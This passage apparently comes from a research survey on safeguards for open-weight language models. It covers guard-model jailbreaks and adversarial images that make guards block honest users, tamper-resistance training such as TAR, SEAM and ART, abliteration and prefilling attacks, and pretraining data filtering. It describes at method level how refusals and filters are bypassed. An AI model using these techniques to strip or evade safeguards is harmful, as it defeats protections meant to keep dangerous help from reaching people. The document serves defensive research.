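That is 32 queries against 19, a large gap for such a small test. The researchers reported whichever of the 100 attempts in each run did best on those 40 queries, which inflates the figure somewhat. But a second, independent run reached 75%, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. The attacks made the guard classify harmful queries as harmless, but the test did not include a model behind the guard, which might still have refused them.

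A careful tester who used only the best published attack would have concluded that gpt-oss-safeguard stopped about half of such attempts. A robustness figure for a published filter can become outdated when a stronger attack appears, even though the weights people have downloaded stay the same.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive testing, but the agents in *Claudini* now do part of this work. They produced little that was new and did much worse without a library of earlier methods, mostly combining and tuning existing attacks. But designers of defences had often failed to do even this, and an agent can do it for a team that has no expert.

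*Claudini* argues that such automated searches should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. This seems right, provided developers don't treat a pass as proof of security, since an agent that finds no successful attack may have searched badly. A developer can run the search before release and train the guard on what it finds, but an attacker can run a better agent on the same weights after release.

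### Making a guard block honest users

An attacker can also try to make a filter block harmless material. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, Shi, Yin and colleagues slightly altered ordinary photographs so that guard models would classify them as unsafe. The attack worked in up to 86% of tests against four open guards, even though the attacker did not know what users would write alongside the pictures.

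Suppose someone posts an altered landscape photo on a photo-sharing site. A user downloads it and asks an editing service to brighten the sky, but the guard blocks the request because it classifies the picture as violent crime. Shi and colleagues could usually also choose which category the guard assigned, with a success rate of about 80% for two categories of crime on Llama Guard 3 Vision. If the service suspends accounts after several violations, an honest customer could lose access without knowing why.

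This attack depends heavily on having a copy of the same guard that the service uses. Fewer than 4% of the altered pictures fooled a guard the researchers hadn't targeted, apparently because the guards process images with different networks. Compressing or blurring the pictures first only reduced the success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%, so an operator can't rely on simple image processing to stop the attack.

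A better remedy might be to refuse only when a second, different guard also flags the picture, much as Apple planned to check matches with a second hash. This would remove most of these false alarms, but a harmful picture would get through if it evaded either guard, so the operator has to decide which error does more damage.

Widening a guard's coverage involves a similar choice. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guard that checks images closed a gap left by text-only guards, but also refused more harmless requests. Those extra refusals give an attacker more opportunities to disrupt the service.

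Some attacks overload the guard instead of fooling it. In tests reported in *From Shield to Target* (2026), an attack that exhausted a guard's computing resources also slowed harmless AI agents sharing the system. Those agents completed 23.3% less work and waited about two minutes for a stuck check to end. When the guard runs out of time, the operator can either let requests through, which lets the attacker past the guard, or block them, which denies honest users the service.

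### Which secrets work like a key?

An operator who uses public filters can still keep some things private. Carlini and colleagues say a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and hard to extract, and these two conditions are a good test of each thing the operator keeps private.

The written policy is easy to replace, since guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral read it from the prompt. Keeping it private delays an attacker but does not protect the filter as a cryptographic key would, because a policy has to describe what the operator wants to block, while a key can be any random number. Two policies against helping with nerve agents will lead to much the same decisions even if they are worded differently, so an attacker needs only a substitute that behaves similarly. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes a way to train one from a service's responses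 and tests it on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In the STACK test, the attack developed on other filters worked a third of the time against filters with more elaborate instructions.

Keeping the threshold secret delays an attacker even less, because someone with a copy of the filter can aim for messages that score far below any threshold the operator could plausibly use. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch those messages would also block many harmless ones.

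Retraining the filter on private data makes a bigger difference, because the attacker's copy then no longer matches. McKenzie and colleagues recommend doing this or starting from a model that was never public. Replacing the weights is harder than replacing a prompt, but perhaps not prohibitively hard for a small guard, since Meta trained the first Llama Guard on a single machine. It is uncertain how much protection retraining gives. Fewer than 4% of Shi and colleagues' altered pictures worked on a different guard, but 33% of the STACK attacks on text did. Neither team tested a privately retrained version of the same public guard, which would resemble the attacker's copy more than an unrelated guard would.

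McKenzie and colleagues also advise operators against publishing filters closely related to the ones they use, or offering them as separate moderation services. This advice conflicts with the reasons for publishing guards. A company that follows it strictly would have to give small platforms a filter less like the one it trusts.

Operators can also keep attackers from learning which layer blocked a request. To do this properly, they have to word all refusals alike and run every check even when the first has already failed, because a quick refusal would reveal that the input filter was responsible. This takes extra computing power, and honest users learn less about what went wrong. It works best if the filters themselves are private. An attacker with exact copies of all the layers can test privately which one would block a request, and the total effort is again close to the sum of the efforts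 needed to get past each layer separately.

Limits on accounts make it harder to send many queries. In UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack succeeded against filters protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, using only information about whether each message was blocked. It needed 660,000 queries in one case and 800,000 in the other, which cost just $330 and $210, but the researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a company closed each account after 1,000 such queries, an attacker would need at least 660 accounts. UK AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many messages, since a filter that checks each message separately cannot detect a search for its weak points.

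That obstacle is much smaller for an attacker who has a copy. The version of the STACK attack that was developed on other filters sent the target service only about 40 queries for each harmful request, because most of the search had happened elsewhere. Account limits and monitoring can still catch someone who sends many harmful requests, but they might miss someone who wants only one answer.

None of these measures fully works like a key, but delay is still useful to an operator. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, though they eventually broke every system they tried. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break. An operator who notices an attack during those hours can close the account, change the policy or install another filter for all users. If the new filter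 is also public, the attacker can download it the same day.

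## TAR: training a model's weights to resist retraining

When an attacker has full control of a model, no operator can step in, so a safeguard has to be part of the model's weights and survive changes to them. The most common change is fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of new examples. A law firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on its contracts, and an attacker can do the same with harmful answers.

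TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is a 2024 training method meant to keep a model's safeguards working after fine-tuning. Its designers presented it as the first method for language models that strongly resists a wide range of fine-tuning attacks.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a request $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

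$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\;p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_n\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

Refusal training has to make harmful answers unlikely, and it can do this by changing only the probabilities of the first few words. Suppose training reduces the probability that a model starts to answer a dangerous question from 90% to 0.1%. The complete answer is now 900 times less likely, even if the probability of each later word, given the words before it, is unchanged. The model almost always refuses, but it could still write the rest of the answer if something got it past the opening words.

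Real models behave much like this. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note that refusals typically appear in the first tokens of a response, and cite earlier research in which a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused. Researchers call such a safeguard shallow. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo it, because the attacker only has to restore the model's willingness to answer, not teach it any chemistry.

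### Training against a simulated attacker

The main version of TAR is meant to make dangerous knowledge inaccessible, not just to preserve refusals. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) first train the model so that text on a dangerous subject produces random-looking internal activity, which the model cannot use to answer questions. Fine-tuning would quickly reverse this, so a second stage trains the model to resist it.

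That stage is a loop within a loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. The program then measures how well the attacked model handles the dangerous subject. In the outer loop, it goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this 750 times. The full objective is

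$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights the developer will release, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after an attack. $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from it. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on $D_{\text{TR}}$, a collection of text on the dangerous subject. The loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low if the unattacked model does well on $D_{\text{retain}}$, a collection of harmless text. The numbers $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set how much each loss counts.

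The second loss has two parts of its own:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the next token of a harmless text $x$. The other part penalises any difference between the model's internal activity, $h_\theta(x)$, and its activity at the start of the second stage, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$.

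The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so a little patience was enough to defeat the safeguard. They got better results by maximising the attacked model's entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

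where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, which means that the model has no idea what comes next. With this loss, the attacker's error stayed high over all 64 steps.

Minimising the objective exactly would require tracing the effect of each of the model's 8 billion weights through 64 training steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, $\text{attack}(\theta)=\theta+\Delta$. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The method can therefore run on eight graphics processors, but training only approximately minimises the objective.

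### What the original tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Meta's open-weight model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for anything directly hazardous. Random guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, leaving out the subjects closest to the dangerous topic. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version of the model and 24 on each of the chemistry and cybersecurity versions, mostly for 500 steps.

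| Subject | WMDP without TAR | WMDP with TAR, before attack | WMDP with TAR, average after attacks | MMLU without TAR | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. In the biology test, the best of the four other methods averaged 61.3% after the attacks. But TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points, a larger loss than it looks because guessing already earns 25%. The biology version lost 12.6 of the 42.3 points by which the original model beat guessing, or about 30%.

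The attacks also varied widely in how well they worked, which the averages don't show. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, but six brought it above 50%, and the most successful reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. An attacker can run all 26 and keep the best result. TAR was notably less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a very common, low-compute method that trains a small number of additional weights.

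TAR also protects best against the kinds of attack simulated during its training. When Tamirisa and colleagues left one type out of the simulations, real attacks of that type brought biology accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 29.7% when it was included. They take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, though developers must think of the attack and train against it before releasing the model.

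Honest users could still fine-tune the model on some subjects. Training on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and recovered hardly any dangerous biology knowledge. Training on data that happened to include text on the restricted subject might damage the model's general ability, which collapses when TAR successfully resists an attack.

A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals, achieved much less. Across five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against it, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

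### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the 2024 preprint of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after "thousands" of steps of fine-tuning, and they reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They narrowed the claim to "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract after another team tested the models they had released.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) first repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model with the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples. The original evaluation had found accuracies of about 25% for two of the attacks and 45% for the third. Those figures lay within the range of the new results, but the highest of the five accuracies exceeded 60% for every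 attack, so an attacker who failed once could try again with a different order.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced part of the problem to a widely used software library, which had overridden their settings for shuffling the data. As a result, the test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. With this corrected, TAR's resistance was consistent across orders for 500 steps but varied at 1,000. The reruns by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they refute the preprint's claim more directly than the published one.

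Some of the dangerous knowledge could be drawn out of the first released model without retraining it. The model scored no better than guessing on the usual test, but it scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in its standard chat format and had people or another language model read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a significant amount of text on the dangerous subject. The corrected model no longer had this weakness, but according to Qi and colleagues it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

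They also examined why TAR sometimes worked. In the first few steps of an attack, the gradients were enormous and apparently changed the weights so much that the model broke. A small change to the attack that kept those steps stable recovered most of the biology knowledge every time. TAR had disrupted the standard attack without removing the knowledge from the model, much like the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found in image classifiers.

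In another test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the harmless text it was supposed to remember, and its dangerous knowledge largely came back. That text could not have taught the model the missing biology, so the biology must still have been in the weights. RepNoise, a similar method that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful requests towards noise, failed in the same way after training on just 100 harmless examples. Pham and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about erased concepts in image models.

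Qi and colleagues also object to reporting averages. Of the preprint's 28 attacks, 20 applied the same basic approach to the same dataset with different settings, while only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which largely broke the safeguard. The average therefore mostly reflected how often TAR resisted one kind of attack. They recommend reporting the worst case and stating exactly which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand. Makers of burglary-resistant safes already do this. A safe rated TL-15 must resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

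A number of fine-tuning steps is a poor substitute for those 15 minutes, because a step can cost very little. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of 10,000 steps in one experiment at about $200. At that rate, 5,000 steps would cost $100 and 500 steps $10, so the change in TAR's abstract makes little difference to an attacker's budget. Those estimates are for small models. Each step costs more on a large model, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size.

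### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of tampering

Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. Researchers who design defences publish tests, but each team has tended to choose its own attacks and measures.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Some simulate accidents, in which a user fine-tunes a model on harmless data and unintentionally weakens its refusals. Most are deliberate, and one alters the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. The search addresses the main weakness of the original TAR tests,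 which a defence could pass because the testers happened to pick bad settings for the attack.

The search looks for the most harmful model that is still useful. Write $H(a)$ for how harmful the model's answers are after an attack with settings $a$, $C(a)$ for its general ability after the attack, and $C_0$ for its ability before. TamperBench reports

$$\max_a H(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(a)\ge 0.9\,C_0 .$$

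Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model's answers to StrongREJECT's requests are compliant, specific and convincing. The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Without the limit, the search cut one model's accuracy on exam questions from 59% to 18%.

Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, two models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with, so size alone did not protect them. Training after pretraining made no consistent difference. It seemed to make Alibaba's Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with, but Meta's Llama 3 models became slightly more harmful after attack, apparently because they gave better answers.

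Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 18% on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. An attacker who wants a capable model would have little reason to start with the TAR version when Meta's original is free to download.

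Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did well against a much weaker attack, which was short and contained little harmful data, once the search had also tuned the defence. One of these, Booster, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Such a defence would not stop someone who reads the published research, but it could still be worth having if it keeps honest users from accidentally damaging a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues also argue.

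TamperBench measures refusals, so its results do not show how well attackers could restore knowledge that a model had never learned.

### Measuring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench scores a model at the end of an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses something, because a safeguard that holds for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same place. They test the model every 100 steps during an attack of 500 and combine two measurements. Safety $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps, and capability $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under their product:

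$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt .$$

The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be divided by the number of steps, $T$. The following two invented models show how the measure works.

| Steps | Model A: safety | Model A: capability | Product | Model B: safety | Model B: capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
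| 200 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining neighbouring products, so the average height in each 100-step interval is halfway between the heights at its two ends. For model A, the five averages are 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which average to a score of 0.18. For model B, they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.21, which average to 0.378.

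Model B scores more than twice as high, although its attacker ends up with a capable model that knows dangerous biology, while model A's attacker gets one that is useless for almost everything. Many developers would prefer model A, because they only need the model to be useful to people who don't attack it. Tamirisa and colleagues say explicitly that a model's general ability after an attack is the attacker's responsibility. The integral gives a safeguard a higher score for lasting longer, but a lower score for ruining the attacker's model.

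TAR came last of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, with a score of about 0.15. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358. TAR scored low partly because of a real fault, which is that its model was already much less capable before the attack. Its average safety of 0.917 means it got only about 8% of the biology questions right, far fewer than guessing would, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. A model that guessed at random would beat TAR, with a score of roughly $0.75\times0.25$, or 0.19.

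The ranking is also a poor guide to which safeguards work, because a capable model can score well without one. A model that answers 65% of the biology questions and 90% of the general ones correctly throughout the attack scores $0.35\times0.90=0.315$, about the same as the undefended Llama in the test. Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish separate curves for safety and capability, which are more informative.

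### Models that break when someone retrains them

Some defences deliberately aim for the kind of collapse seen in model A. SEAM, a method from 2025, makes a model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. TAR tries to stop the attacker from making progress, whereas SEAM makes that progress damage the model's other abilities. As Kuo and colleagues explain, SEAM compares the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers with the gradient of its error on harmless ones. It trains the model to make their cosine similarity, the measure that Stable Diffusion's safety checker applied to pictures and phrases, as low as possible. At the lowest value, $-1$, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so every step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at harmless ones.

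Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of several small models and tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Abliteration removes the internal signal associated with refusal, and prefilling makes the model continue an answer that already begins by agreeing. Across models and three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliteration had the following effect.

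| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, because its trap works only if someone computes gradients and follows them. TAR held up better, but it had let through 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, and the paper gives its rate after abliteration on that test as 33% in one place and 77% in another. TAR had again lost general ability, answering 47.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM, so some of its apparent resistance may be lost ability.

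In these figures, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of 96 variants worked, which favours the attacker. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate. Prefilling alone added less than ten percentage points on this model and worked better on smaller ones. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps instead of the original 64, so a fully trained version might resist attacks better.

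*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, reached a similar conclusion with three other open-weight models. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had received safety training from pretraining onwards. Manipulating the prompts or the models' internal activity substantially increased harmful responses without any retraining. The study recommends that developers test models at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights before release.

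### What ART repaired

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which borrows TAR's idea of training against a simulated attacker. The program repeatedly removes the model's refusal signal, measures how readily the altered model produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make such answers less likely. A developer can use ART alone or add it to another safeguard. The table shows how many BeaverTails requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

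| Safeguard | After harmful fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 76.6% | 99% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART made abliteration less effective in every combination, but on its own it did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR worked best overall, but still let through two thirds of the requests after abliteration. With ART alone, a small Gemma model from Google also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from 0%.

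TAR's 83% in this table is hard to reconcile with the 26% that Kuo and colleagues reported for abliteration on the same set of requests in their first experiment, though the two experiments used different set-ups. A developer who saw only one of these figures would judge TAR's effectiveness very differently from one who saw only the other.

Developers could add another simulated attack to training for each new weakness, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes the related approach of making the simulated attacks stronger. But attackers can still choose their method after the defense is fixed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the newer methods conceptually promising but notes that nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model.

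Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. TAR's main version tried to remove it from a finished model, but the knowledge came back after further training on harmless text. Pretraining data filtering instead keeps the knowledge out of the training data.

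## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model cannot output dangerous knowledge it never learned, so developers can filter that material out of the pretraining data. An attacker then has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which should take more work than recovering knowledge that is still in the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with and some without text related to biological weapons, and then tried to teach the missing material to the models trained without it.

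### Building the filter

The filter had to use little computation per document, because modern training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien's team began with 24,453 documents on sensitive biology that the makers of WMDP, the question set used to test TAR, had collected for research. A language model listed the key terms in these documents, and a simple program searched the training data for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went into training without further checks.

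A classifier could then examine the flagged documents. The team had trained this small language model on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and other text. Because it processed only flagged documents, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens made up a final phase with a larger share of specialised and instructional text. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% there, because almost half of the flagged documents were classified as harmless. The strong filter removed those too, because the team preferred losing harmless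 text to letting dangerous text through.

### What the filtered models could answer

WMDP's biology questions have four possible answers each, and a model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder test of 1,076 questions, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four answers together.

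The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. Circuit breaking is a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The filtered models showed no overall loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

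The models were small by 2025 standards. The team trained them only until the unfiltered version got half of WMDP's biology questions right, and did not turn them into chatbots. The answers to WMDP's questions are also not directly hazardous, so the scores do not measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

In the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 sensitive documents for about 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this far better than models with circuit breaking. The team estimated that safeguards added after pretraining had rarely withstood more than a few hundred steps, and that filtering therefore improved on them more than tenfold. The team left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive to train and had damaged other models' general ability.

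The results of a gentler attack are better evidence that the knowledge was really missing. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a kind of test that TAR had failed. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps costs about $50, and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They expect the data to be the larger obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents, a relatively harmless substitute for truly hazardous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the hazardous material would be harder to assemble. But nobody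 has measured how good an attacker's documents need to be, so the cost of the data remains a guess.

### Giving the model the missing text

A filtered model can still understand biology that it is given in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote, with another language model's help, 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of sensitive papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore find text it had never trained on and explain it to the user.

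How much this helps an attacker depends on the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model. Honest researchers can also benefit by giving a filtered model the papers they are working on. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could also offer a database of sensitive papers to trusted users only.

Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts, so the team combined it with filtering. The combination did best overall when the attacks were tried separately, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. An attacker with full control of the model can do both, so adding circuit breaking doesn't fully make up for the weakness of filtering.

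The team also tried to replace the missing biology with false biology. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text taught the models enough about biology to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

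### Halving the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data achieved much less. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not made the same cut. After both models were trained to stop refusing, their biology scores were about equal.

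Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering, and halving a dataset is a weak way to remove a fact. If ten papers describe a laboratory technique and the developer discards a random half of all papers, the chance of removing all ten is about one in a thousand. O'Brien's strong filter would have removed any of the ten that contained two listed terms.

The two OpenAI models in the comparison differed in other ways, which may have hidden a small effect, and the comparison tested the halved datasets, not the hazard filters. Wallace and colleagues see a possible advantage in the result, because an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology that OpenAI left out.

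Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for other models because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it. A statement that a company "filtered the training data" could therefore describe either of these very different efforts.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss dangerous passages in the documents that remain. Models can learn even from short passages. In 2019, OpenAI found that GPT-2 had picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. It used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep a model from learning medicine without harming its knowledge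 of biology, a closely related subject.

The classifier judged each token in context, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. In the stronger of two versions, the program replaced every medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. A page about the Syrian war could stay in the training data without its sentence on a skin disease.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to become equally good, or equally bad, at predicting medical text. Write $L_{\text{full}}(C)$ for the error of an unfiltered model trained with computing power $C$, and $L_{\text{filt}}(C)$ for that of a filtered one. They found the smaller amount $C'$ for which

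$$L_{\text{full}}(C')=L_{\text{filt}}(C)$$

and reported the slowdown $C/C'$. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token filtering. So the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that had received one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored near chance on medical exams and told one questioner that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Its biology scores fell only slightly.

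The slowdown grew with model size, from 61 million weights upwards. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend up to 5 billion weights. The gap widens because an unfiltered model gains much more medical knowledge as it grows, while a filtered one has little data to learn it from.

But closing a large gap does not always take much fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a standard unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as much. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining.

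The factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different unlearning methods and tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Rathi and Radford tested how well it predicted text. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough medicine to pass an exam. A developer who quotes a resistance figure should therefore say which ability the attacker was trying to restore.

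Filtering has a drawback for honest users, because a model that can't help with a weapon may also be unable to help with a vaccine. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding separate modules to the network and training it to store knowledge of each sensitive subject in a different module. The developer can then remove the virology module from the public version and keep it for a trusted laboratory, without training the model twice. In their tests, the model without the module performed much like one trained on filtered data.

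### Why attitudes are harder to filter out

Filtering seems to work much less well against toxic language or willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered models. They also attacked some of the filtered models from one study and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

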